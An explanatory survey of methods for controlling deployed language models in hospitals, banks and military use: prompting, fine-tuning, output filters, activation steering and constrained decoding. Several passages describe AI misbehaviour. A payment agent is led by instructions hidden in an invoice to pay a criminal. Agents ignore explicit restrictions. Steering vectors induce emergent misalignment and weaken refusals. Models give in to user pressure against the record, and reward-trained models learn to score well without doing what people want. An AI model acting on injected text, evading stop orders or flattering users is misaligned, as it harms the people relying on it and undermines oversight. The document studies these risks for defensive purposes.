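# Fine-grained control of deployed language models in health, finance and defence

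## Language models in critical work and the usual ways of controlling them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Hospitals, banks and armed forces now use such models for work in which one wrong output can injure someone, lose money or misdirect force. Most use a model that a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (the vendor) trained for general purposes, and each organisation (the deployer) adapts it to a particular job. Control is whatever the vendor and deployer do to keep the model within the limits of that job. It is fine-grained when it can determine a single output or action, and coarse when it only changes the model's overall behaviour.

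Much of the work so far is clerical. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the patient-record system of a European university hospital. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information, summarise records and draft notes. Other projects involve patient care more directly. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has pilots of AI prescribing and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

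### How a language model produces text

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the tokens so far it calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this one comes next. Software then picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the output is complete. An output of n tokens therefore has the probability

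P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the prompt is all the text that the model received beforehand. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can bring different answers on different days. The calculation also gives every token a probability above zero. A better prompt or more training can make a wrong dose rarer, but neither makes it impossible, and the wrong dose may differ from the right one by a single token. An injection of 5 mg of morphine is an ordinary dose for an adult in severe pain; 50 mg can kill.

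This calculation does not compare the text with the facts, as Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) pointed out in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Newer models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and many can look things up with software tools. These methods make errors less likely but usually do not eliminate them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts.

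Two kinds of numbers inside the model matter for control. The weights are the strengths of the connections between its processing units. Training sets them, and they stay the same across conversations. The activations are the values those units take as the model processes a text, layer by layer, and they change with every token. The model in Yuksel's hospital, Qwen3-235B, has about 235 billion weights, and engineers cannot tell by reading them what it will do with a given patient's record.

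### From the vendor to the ward, the bank and the command post

The controls a deployer can use depend on how it obtains the model. Many deployers connect through an API (application programming interface), which carries text from their software to the vendor's computers and carries the answer back. The deployer then sees neither weights nor activations. Cloud companies offer similar access. Anthropic, the vendor of the Claude models, mentions Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry in its developer documentation. Other deployers buy a finished product with a model already inside, which leaves them little to adjust except the product's settings. Britain's National Health Service did this, as Shroff (2026) reported in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*.

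Some vendors publish the weights for anyone to download. Yuksel's hospital runs its model on its own premises, inside its own network. A deployer in that position can retrain the weights, watch the activations and keep one version for as long as it likes. It also has to supply the safeguards a vendor would otherwise operate.

A deployed model usually starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that sets out the model's role, its limits and the form its answers should take. Vendors write the system prompts for their own chat apps, and deployers who use the API write their own. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's updates to its app prompts do not apply to the API. A bank that tries out a model in the vendor's app and then buys API access may therefore find that the model behaves differently. If a developer using Anthropic's toolkit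 for building agents does not set a system prompt, the model gets a minimal default that lacks the security and safety instructions in the company's own coding product.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling software tools. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a tool and the details to pass to it, for example to read a record or send a payment. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text, which the model then continues. Someone has to act on a chatbot's mistake before it has consequences, but an agent's mistake can itself be an action, so people have fewer chances to step in. The risk of error also grows with the number of steps. If each step had an independent 99% chance of success, a 50-step task would finish without an error only about 60% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because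 real agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes and sometimes build on them.

### Three cases and what each can tolerate

The three cases that follow are invented, and so are their tolerances. A real deployer would have to set its own.

In a hospital, an assistant reads the patient's record and drafts medication orders specifying the drug, dose, route and timing. A clinician signs each one. The hospital can tolerate a draft that leaves the dose blank and asks for the patient's weight, or one that proposes a more expensive equivalent of the usual drug, but not a tenfold dose, a drug to which the patient is allergic, or an order in the wrong patient's record. If the assistant drafts 2,000 orders a day and 99.9% are right, two a day are still wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the errors are and whether the clinician notices them. Some of the evidence on how often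 models get doses wrong comes from interested parties. For example, Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, covered research by Doximity, a clinical AI company, in which Doximity's own dose-checking tool outperformed the general-use models.

A bank's agent prepares payments by reading invoices, matching them to orders and filling in the payee, account, amount and date. Holding a payment for an afternoon so that a person can check it does little harm, and staff can correct a wrong cost code later, but a transfer to a criminal's account may be impossible to recover. A criminal can cause such a transfer without breaking into the bank by hiding a line of instructions to the agent in an invoice, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The bank has an advantage over the hospital because it counts its losses in money. It can decide how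 much it is willing to lose in a day and cap the agent's payments accordingly.

The military tool summarises intelligence reports for officers who review proposed targets, and takes no action itself. Clumsy wording in a summary does no harm, nor does occasional excess doubt, which sends the officer back to the originals. But a summary that changes "possibly" to "confirmed", or omits the only report that families have moved into a building, can contribute to those families' deaths. An officer who reads only the summary can't tell that a report is missing. The error rate is also hard to measure, because someone has to read all the originals to find what the tool left out, and the originals may themselves be wrong.

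### Prompting, fine-tuning and filtering

Prompting is the easiest way to change what a model does. The hospital might write into the system prompt that the assistant must never propose more than the maximum dose in the hospital's drug list, and must ask when a weight is missing. The model processes these instructions as tokens like any others, and they shift the probabilities of everything that follows. To give such instructions more force, vendors train models to rank them by source. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which neither deployers nor users can override some rules, but either can change a larger set of defaults. Models learn this ranking through training, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow it, because training cannot cover every situation and sometimes teaches a different lesson from the intended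 one. Anthropic tells developers that an instruction in a user's message carries "marginally less weight" than the same text in the system prompt. That small difference would do little to protect a bank's payment rules from conflicting instructions in an invoice.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, a vendor takes a model trained on general text and trains it further on a narrower set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. A deployer with suitable data, and with access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, can add another round. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. The scores only approximate what people want, so a poorly designed process can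 teach the model to produce outputs that score well but that people don't want. Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, replaces most of the human rankings with a model's evaluations against written principles. All these methods alter weights that the model also uses for every other task. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that training even a quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects". Their example is a rule always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, which might teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the person it is helping. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding and give no measurements.

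An output filter checks a model's text before anyone sees it, without changing the model itself. The filter is usually a second, smaller model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It scores each output, and if the score is above a chosen threshold, the software blocks the text, flags it or removes the offending part. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but also blocks more good ones. Input filters check users' requests in the same way. Many of these tools grew out of social media moderation, so they look for kinds of content, such as abuse or instructions for weapons. An order for 50 mg of morphine may be wrong for a particular patient, but it contains no suspicious words. To detect the error, a filter would need the patient's record and a rule about doses, which would make it a different sort of control.

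Ji and colleagues surveyed these methods in December 2023 and judged them to be "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". They warned that a control that stops a model from producing violent text might also leave it unable to describe the plot of an R-rated film. They found that removing harmful material from the training text, which only vendors can do, was similarly imprecise. In one study they cited, a model trained this way produced less harmful text but also did worse on standard tests of ability. No technique available at the time could guarantee that a model would never produce an undesirable output.

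That verdict is three years old, and models have since improved so much that error rates from 2023 are of little use. Its point about precision has held up better. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models? (2026)* compares methods of steering a model at three levels of detail, and finds that broad targets are easy to reach while most methods fail at the finest level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, notes that fabricated answers have become less common, but still finds no combination of methods that gives the reliability critical domains require. A lower error rate is not a guarantee, so deployers who need one cannot get it by waiting for error rates to fall further.

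### Two meanings of control

Prompting and fine-tuning shape what a model tends to do. Control can also mean the authority to intervene while a system is running, and Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, reserve the term "controllability" for this sense. They define it as a system's ability to remain "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" by explicit signals during use, while keeping its ordinary usefulness when nobody sends such a signal. The usefulness condition matters because a system that refused all work would also be easy to restrain.

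Suppose the bank's agent is halfway through 200 payments when the fraud team learns that an attacker has taken over a supplier's mailbox. Good training may have made the agent wary of changed account numbers, but the fraud team needs to halt the batch at once and be sure that the agent will not resume it by another route. A stop order sent only as a message in the conversation influences the agent's next token, but the agent might not obey it. Closing the channel through which payments leave the bank would stop them whatever the agent tends to do.

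Li and colleagues argue that the two kinds of control are complementary, because authority is needed exactly when a model's default behaviour turns out to be inadequate or in dispute. This is their answer to the objection that a sufficiently well-trained model would obey every legitimate stop order, which would make the second kind of control only the first done properly. They support the argument with tests in which agents carried on despite explicit restrictions, though nobody has yet fully built the architecture they propose as a design target. They also accept that stronger control brings needless blocking, extra engineering and disputes over who may interrupt. Their argument seems right insofar as deployers in critical work should not have to rely on a model's default behaviour to make it stop.

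Authority during use offers less protection in the case of the military summary. An officer can switch the tool off, but has no reason to do so if an omission goes unnoticed, and the harm comes from what the officer believes as a result. Control there has to depend more on shaping the model's tendencies and on independent checks of the text. The medication case lies in between, because the clinician can withhold a signature, but how well this works depends on how closely the clinician is paying attention.

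Even vendors who generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules make an exception for cases like these. Askell and Carlsmith hold that clear rules make most sense when errors are so serious that people must be able to predict and check the model's behaviour. Such rules suit a maximum dose or a payment limit, but not an instruction like "Summarise these reports fairly", which no rule will make predictable and checkable.

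### Five questions to put to any control

Comparing controls as different as a system prompt and a human signature requires a common test. Li and colleagues say a controllable system must have five properties: authority, interruptibility, enforceability during use, persistence and auditability. The questions below overlap with these properties but give more attention to precision and side effects, where the older tools were weakest.

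1. Does it hit its target? The target has to be the one the job requires. A prompt that makes a hospital assistant sound more careful has missed if the doses stay the same.
2. What else does it change? A side effect is an unwanted change in the model's other behaviour. An assistant that has learned caution about opioids may propose too little morphine for a patient dying of cancer, and a test that counts only overdoses will record this as a success.
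3. Does it last through a long task? An instruction at the top of a conversation may have less hold after a hundred tool calls and several long documents. A limit in the payment system applies to the hundredth payment exactly as it did to the first.
4. Who can override it? The right people must be able to, at any hour, and the wrong people must not. Candidates include the vendor, the deployer's own staff, the user at the keyboard and the stranger who wrote the invoice.
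5. What evidence supports it? An average over test questions supports a claim about averages. It matters who ran the test, on which version of the model, and whether the cases resembled the deployer's own. For a rule in ordinary software the evidence can be of another kind, since an engineer can read the rule and work out what it will block.

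## Prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering compared

A deployer that holds a model's weights can shape its behaviour by prompting, by fine-tuning, or by activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it runs. Much of steering's appeal is that its strength is a single number, which the deployer can raise, lower or set to zero between requests. A system prompt has no such setting, and fine-tuning produces new weights that someone has to store, test and, if they turn out badly, replace. Steering would allow much finer control than prompting if the model's behaviour closely followed the strength setting. So far behaviour mostly hasn't done so, and a well-written prompt is still the strongest baseline.

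### How activation steering works

A hospital may want its assistant to stick to the patient's record when a user insists on something the record does not support. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) builds such a control from pairs of short texts. In one pair, both texts start with a record that lists an allergy to the painkiller Percocet and ask whether the record supports an allergy to naproxen. They differ only in their endings, where one answers that it does not and the other agrees that the patient is allergic to naproxen.

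The simplest recipe for turning such pairs into a control is difference of means:

1. Run all the texts through the model and record the activations at one chosen layer. For each token they form a long list of numbers, or vector, written h. In Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google that researchers often use for these tests, the list has 3,584 entries.
2. Average the vectors over the wanted endings, average them over the unwanted endings, and subtract: v = mean(h, wanted) − mean(h, unwanted).
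3. When a real request comes in, add a multiple of v at the same layer, usually at every token, so that h becomes h + αv.
4. Try several values of the strength α on spare questions and keep the one that works best.

If the vectors had three entries instead of 3,584, the wanted average might be (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and the unwanted one (0.3, 0.2, 0.7). Then v is (0.6, 0, −0.2), and a strength of 2 adds (1.2, 0, −0.4) to the layer's output. The middle entry of v is 0 because it was the same in both averages. The subtraction likewise removes most of what the texts have in common, such as the patient and the language, and leaves a direction that runs from giving in towards holding firm.

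The later layers compute next-token probabilities from the altered vector as they would from any other. Steering therefore only shifts the probabilities, as a prompt does, and the model can still output 50 mg at any setting of α.

Choosing α is hard because too small a value changes nothing and too large a value makes the text incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026), only 4 of 313 answers were still coherent when the strength of one vector was raised to 5. Tripathi's team looked for the smallest strength that produced the wanted behaviour, and used automatic checks to see whether the answers kept their medical content and fluency.

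### Learned steering and low-rank fine-tuning

Difference of means computes v without checking it against the text the steered model writes. Learned methods add this check by training an initial vector until the steered model favours good answers over bad ones. RePS, one of the better learned methods, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took a different route and asked what a prompt itself does to the activations. They computed the activations for the same response with and without an instruction in front of it, and subtracted. The instruction had changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. In their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), the push at each token depends on the activations there:

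h becomes h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and z, w and b are all learned in training. In the main version, they are trained to make the steered activations resemble those that a successful prompt produces. A-PSR, the variant that applies this at every layer, generally did best.

Low-rank fine-tuning, usually known as LoRA, changes the weights, but cheaply. The weights of a layer form a large matrix W that multiplies the incoming vector x. LoRA leaves W alone and trains a correction made of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

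(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. In a rank-4 correction, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they have 32,768 entries. A deployer can keep many such corrections for one model and swap them as needed. These corrections are also close to steering. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the correction adds one fixed direction with a strength that depends on the input, which is almost what PSR does.

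### Broad targets and exact words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tests prompting and steering on SteerEval, a benchmark of 7,560 samples, using three open models with seven to nine billion weights. The targets concern personality, sentiment or language features, and each has three levels of detail. For example, an answer should express autonomy at the coarsest level, express it by presenting decisions as the speaker's own at the middle level, and contain the term "self-authored" at the finest. A judge model marked every answer from 0 to 4 for expressing the target, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which stays low if any one of them is low.

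On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 3.10, or 3.12 with three worked examples. RePS scored 2.56, difference of means 1.98, and the model with no control 0.81. The ranking was much the same on the other two models.

The averages obscure a sharp drop in the score for difference of means, which the paper's text gives as 2.76 at the coarsest level and 0.07 at the finest. (Averaging the paper's table gives 3.00 and 0.09.) In the table, the score is still about 2.85 at the middle level, so nearly all of the loss occurs between the middle level, a manner of speaking, and the finest, a particular word. The uncontrolled model also scores 0.07 at the finest level, so the vector had no effect there. RePS still scores 1.72 there, and prompting stays around 3 at every level.

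A likely reason is that an average over whole answers captures the general character of a text, while a required word appears at one position. A prompt can contain the word itself, and a deployer could use the same method. The result counts against steering for the hospital, which needs control as fine as "5 mg" as well as coarse targets like "be careful with opioids". Prompting also fell short of a perfect score, even though including a given word is an easy task. Deployers who need an exact format can enforce it more reliably by restricting which tokens the model may pick.

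### Side effects, and a benchmark that steering wins

Heyman and Vandeputte seem to have found the opposite. They tested 500 target concepts per model on AxBench, a benchmark Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Its score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of ratings for how well an answer expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the question and how fluent it is. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with A-PSR scored 1.120 and prompting scored 1.075. The gap was wider on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, at 0.871 against 0.731, although the steered answers from that model were noticeably less relevant.

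In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) then tested 23 methods, including A-PSR, low-rank fine-tuning and prompting, on the same two models using a suite called SteerScope. Eleven of its 15 measures track side effects, including changes in general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, compliance with dangerous requests and refusal of harmless ones. Every activation method that was more effective than prompting also had larger side effects overall. On Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR raised expression of the target by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened results on the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12 percentage points.

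The figures for Gemma-2-2B in English, on 50 targets, illustrate the trade-off. All scores range from 0 to 2, and changes are relative to the model without any control.

| Method | Gain in expressing the target | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
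| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The two papers are compatible, because Yang and colleagues also found A-PSR ahead of prompting on AxBench's score. The advantage disappears once the comparison includes harm that AxBench does not measure. A method can score well on AxBench's three marks by putting the concept into the answer, even if the model has become worse at arithmetic.

Still, the SteerScope result does not favour prompting for every use. A-PSR reached levels of expression that prompting did not, so someone who needs a strong effect and can accept less relevant answers might reasonably choose it. The overall figure also gives all eleven side effects equal weight, whereas a hospital would care about some more than others. Yang's team tested the effect of weighting with a million random sets of weights. When the sets were drawn evenly from all possible mixes, prompting remained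 unbeaten (no other method was both more effective and less harmful) in more than 99.8% of draws. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the share dropped to 88.6% on the smaller model and 92.1% on the larger. A deployer that cares about only two or three side effects is in the second situation and would have to run its own comparison.

With questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the methods mostly still produced the intended effect, but on the smaller model, 11 of 13 reduced relevance more than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. A hospital that tuned its steering on English questions and checked only for the intended effect in other languages would miss these losses.

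Steering looks more useful as an addition to a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested format instructions that a program can check. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting alone achieved 85.7% accuracy, the best steering method alone 71.9%, and one combination of the two 93.1%. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, a combination raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8%, while coherence fell from 84.6 to 82.2. They think one direction per layer is not enough to reproduce the prompt's effect for some of these instructions.

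### Getting a chosen amount

Many instructions are a matter of degree. An officer may want an intelligence summary that is fairly short and very careful about uncertainty. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well prompts can set these degrees. The researchers asked three open models, with 11 to 14 billion weights, for texts that showed a trait at one of five levels. A judge model compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the requested order and the judge's order, where 1 means the orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

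Prompting usually worked well for one trait at a time. For short arguments, the correlation between requested and actual persuasiveness was 0.81 for the Llama model, 0.98 for Gemma and 0.96 for Qwen. When the prompt also fixed a level of humour, these fell to 0.58, 0.83 and 0.84. In descriptions written from structured data, Llama's correlation for humour dropped from 0.73 to 0.17 when the prompt also asked for random levels of persuasiveness. Clarity was hard to control even alone. Gemma's correlation for clarity on structured data was only 0.15, and it fell to −0.25 when the prompt also fixed a level of politeness, meaning that texts meant to be clearer tended to be less clear.

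Rank correlation is also a lenient test. Five texts in the right order score 1 even if four are almost indistinguishable. Even with a perfect score, a user who asked for "moderately cautious" may still get something far too cautious.

*DIAL* (2026), by a team in Singapore and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes steering trained for the amounts in between. Ordinary steering learns from texts that either have a trait or lack it, so its training contains no example of half-strength. DIAL obtains such examples by blending the model's own next-token probabilities with and without the instruction:

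P(token at strength α) ∝ P(token without instruction)^(1−α) × P(token with instruction)^α

At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting. Lower values weaken the instruction and higher values exaggerate it. If only two tokens are possible and the instruction raises the probability of one from 20% to 60%, the blend gives that token 38% at α = 0.5 and 90% at α = 2. Computing the blend takes two runs of the model per token, so the team trained a small add-on that changes the activations so that a single run produces roughly the same result, at any strength from 0.5 to 2. The add-on reads the instruction as text, so it works for new instructions without a new vector for each.

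The add-on's effect can be adjusted by changing its strength, α. On 100 concepts that were not in the training data, the score for expressing the concept rose steadily from 0.20 at α = 0.5 to 1.42 at α = 2, on a scale of 0 to 2. Prompting scored 1.29. In one common serving system, the model kept 96–99% of its normal throughput with the add-on. The add-on also acts at every token, while the effect of an instruction given once can weaken as a conversation grows, and it did better than prompting in tests over several turns.

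The add-on was less precise than prompting on checkable instructions. A version trained on a wider range of instructions got Gemma-2-9B to 53.8% at full strength, against 72.8% for prompting. Combining the two reached 76.9% at α = 1. The team reports that high strengths can still make answers less coherent. One of its examples is a company rule against giving investment advice, with a setting for how closely the model should follow it. A bank would have no use for the lower settings, and even the highest would only make breaches less frequent.

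### What formal controllability means

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, to examine whether a model can produce every requested amount of a property. They treat a conversation as a system with a starting text, a series of user inputs and a measured property of the model's reply, such as a formality score between 0 and 1. A value of that property is reachable from a starting text if some series of inputs leads to it. The model is controllable over a range of values if it can reach all of them from every starting text.

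Nobody can try every input, so the team samples. It sorts the values into N bins and ignores any bin that turns up with a probability below some small p. A bin with probability p escapes m independent runs with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing at least one of N such bins is no more than N(1 − p)^m. To keep that chance below δ, a tester needs at least

m = ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

runs from each starting text (and never fewer than N). A further formula gives the number of starting texts, after which the claim covers most of them, for example 90%, and not all.

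The proof assumes nothing about the model except that the measured property has a limited range. The other conditions are more restrictive in practice. The runs must be independent draws from inputs and starting texts that the tester has chosen. The guarantee holds only for that choice and for the program that scores the replies, so it does not carry over to a new prompt template or a different mix of patients.

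In the experiments, three small models had five turns to reach a requested level of formality, with feedback after each attempt. None was fully controllable without examples in the prompt. Five examples made Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B fully controllable, but not SmolLM3-3B. The models often overshot, even when the feedback stated both the requested and actual scores. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but without examples the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate on simpler tasks, such as producing a string of a given length.

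Controllability in this sense means that some input leads to the wanted value. The hospital's problem is closer to the reverse, since it wants to know that no ordinary input leads to a tenfold dose. The same formula can address that, but it requires about 369,000 runs from a single starting text if there are two bins, safe and unsafe, the accepted chance of error is 5%, and unsafe replies as rare as 1 in 100,000 matter.

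### Harm that spreads

A control can also damage behaviour that seems unrelated to its target. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Cao's team tested whether steering can cause it too. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran 6,000 coding requests through both it and the original, and used the average difference in activations as their steering vector. They then added this vector to the original model at three times its natural size and gave the steered model two standard sets of harmful requests. They counted the answers that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent.

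On one of these sets, StrongREJECT, the original Qwen3.5-27B gave no such answers, while the fine-tuned version gave them 19.81% of the time and the steered version 23.32%. Qwen2.5-32B went from 1.60% to 21.73% with fine-tuning and to 57.51% with steering. Fine-tuning lowered Llama3.1-8B's rate from 2.24% to 0.64%, but the steered version reached 20.45%. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice also raised the rates on Qwen3.5-27B.

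Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more harmful than the fine-tuning from which the vector was derived, but the effect depends heavily on the steering strength. In a separate series of runs on Qwen3.5-27B, the vector produced harmful answers in 0.32% of cases at its natural size and in 37.38% at two and a half times that size. The main danger for a deployer may therefore be that someone can make a harmless model harmful by raising the strength, without changing any weights, rather than that steering is inherently worse. The source of the vector also matters. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so a hospital that steers with sound examples is not repeating this experiment. But the team also cites a study by Xiong and colleagues in which vectors for harmless purposes, such as keeping a model to a structured output format, made it easier for attackers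 to get past the model's refusals.

Steering can undo part of the damage done by fine-tuning on bad data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. On a separate honesty test, the steered model did better than the original model. Because at least one answer in five was still misaligned after steering, a bank that had fine-tuned its model on badly chosen data would be safer going back to the old weights.

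### Tests on patient records, and who can steer

Clinical tests of steering exist, though they are few and small. Tripathi's team added a gate to the method so that it would leave ordinary questions alone. Two small detectors read the user's latest message, one for false claims and one for pressure, and the strength of the push follows their readings. In one example, a plain question about which hospital service a patient is under gets a push of zero. A demand that the model change its answer and agree gets 0.82 on the pressure dial. (Such detectors can also raise an alarm, which makes them useful for monitoring.)

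The test used 200 reconstructed hospital discharge summaries. In one case the user insists on a blood potassium of 6.2 mmol/L where the record has 4.2. The unsteered model accepts the false figure and recommends calcium gluconate, a treatment for dangerously high potassium. The steered model keeps to the record and does not recommend it. In 600 conversations where a user kept pressing a medical model with four billion weights, the unsteered model gave up its correct answer in 570. Steering made it hold out longer in 551 of those. This is a large effect on a real clinical risk, but a model that holds out longer may still give in. The system prompt also asked only for a helpful clinical assistant that uses the record, so the comparison does not show how much a firm instruction to trust the record would have achieved. Firmness is also a drawback when the record is wrong and the clinician is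 right.

*Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) reports on separate steering vectors for triage, for recalling facts from the medical literature and for advice to patients. Averaged over several models, steering improved accuracy and reduced safety errors in all three tasks, most clearly in advice to patients. All three tasks use questions whose answers researchers can mark. Neither clinical paper's main results cover drafting an order for a real ward, where unwanted changes in the model's behaviour would matter as much as the intended ones.

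Most of the other evidence is further from critical work. The head-to-head comparisons used models with 1.2 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than those vendors sell today, and their targets were mostly matters of style. Judge models did much of the marking. When AxBench checked its judge against five people, the judge's correlation with them (0.58) was about the same as their correlation with one another (0.57), and neither is high. Larger models will probably follow prompts better, as they did in Cheng's tests. It is unclear whether they will also respond better to steering, and within the Qwen3.5 family Cao's harmful vector tended to do more damage in the larger models.

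Many deployers cannot choose activation steering themselves. A bank that uses a closed model through an API usually cannot read or change the model's activations, so it can steer only if the vendor offers this as a service. Yuksel's hospital runs an open model on its own machines and could already use steering, but it would have to maintain the vectors it built. A steering vector is fitted to a particular model's activations, and Tripathi and colleagues rebuilt theirs for each model they used. The honesty vector from the original Llama still worked after the model was fine-tuned on financial data, so a vector can keep working after some changes to the weights, but a hospital would have to test this after every update. A prompt also needs retesting on a new model, but its text can be reused.

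## Constraining answers, checking them and withholding doubtful ones

Prompting, fine-tuning and steering always leave a wrong token possible. Ordinary software around the model can forbid tokens outright while the model writes, compare the finished answer with data the deployer already holds, and withhold it if it looks unreliable. Forbidding tokens gives a firm guarantee, but only about the form of an answer. Guarantees about content are harder to get, and the existing ones cover less than they seem to.

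### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding blocks every next token that would break a fixed output format. The deployer writes the format down as a grammar or, more often, as a schema for JSON, a common notation for passing data between programs. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar still allows. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, which engineers call masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

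P(token, constrained) = P(token) / Z if the grammar allows the token, and 0 if not

Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

The hospital's medication order might have three fields: a drug from the hospital's list, a numeric dose in milligrams, and a route, which must be "oral", "intravenous" or "subcutaneous". In the drug field, the software allows only tokens that continue a name on the list, and in the dose field, only digits and a decimal point. Suppose that at the route field the model gives "oral" 50%, "intravenous" 30%, "mouth" 15% and "IV" 5%, each as a single token. The last two are not allowed, so Z is 0.8, and rescaling gives "oral" 62.5% and "intravenous" 37.5%. The pharmacy's software will always be able to read the route. But if the patient cannot swallow, "oral" is wrong, and masking has raised its probability from 50% to 62.5%.

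Restricting the drug field to a hospital's list can also make the model name the wrong drug. Suppose the model is about to order hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. The list does not include it, but does include hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and no other name starting with "hydr". If the model's vocabulary splits both names after "hydr", the model writes "hydr", which the grammar allows, and can then only continue with "oxyzine", producing a correctly formatted order for the wrong drug. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls masking myopic because it considers only the next token. A hospital can reduce the risk by adding "not on the list" to the permitted answers, which gives the model a valid answer when the drug is missing.

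The grammar could also include a maximum dose, but this can hide errors. If the limit is 10 mg and the model is about to write 50 one digit at a time, the mask blocks the zero and the order becomes 5 mg. That may be the right dose, but nobody finds out that the model would have written ten times as much. A separate check that rejected the 50 would leave a record of it.

### Effects on reliability, accuracy and speed

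Constrained decoding makes small models much more reliable at producing correctly structured output. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), it raised the share of outputs that fitted the required schema from between 78.6% and 92.9%, depending on the model, to 100%. It did not help when a model misunderstood the instruction, for example by leaving out a tool call.

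The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six tools on about 10,000 real-world schemas, and the best supported twice as many as the worst. OpenAI's and Google's tools accepted the fewest schemas, but rarely produced invalid outputs for those they accepted. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) found that, with more complex grammars, the share of constrained outputs that were valid was usually still below 100%. A model can also reach its token limit halfway through an order, so the receiving system still has to check that the order is complete.

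Researchers disagree about whether format rules make models reason worse. Lee and colleagues compared free answers with answers in JSON and three other formats on mathematics, science and logic questions. Across six open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while masking accounted for 1.6 points. Three of the four closed models lost little or nothing when only the prompt asked for a format. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did badly when masking enforced formats other than JSON. Its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points with XML.

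Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that masking did no harm when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same, and often helped. They also prove that masking never lowers the probability of a correct final answer that the grammar allows. If the model gives that answer probability P, masking changes it to P divided by the product of the Z values, where each Z is the total probability of the tokens allowed at one step and so is at most 1. The gains were largest, up to 17.4%, when the grammar also excluded impossible values, for instance by requiring four letters in a puzzle whose answer has four letters.

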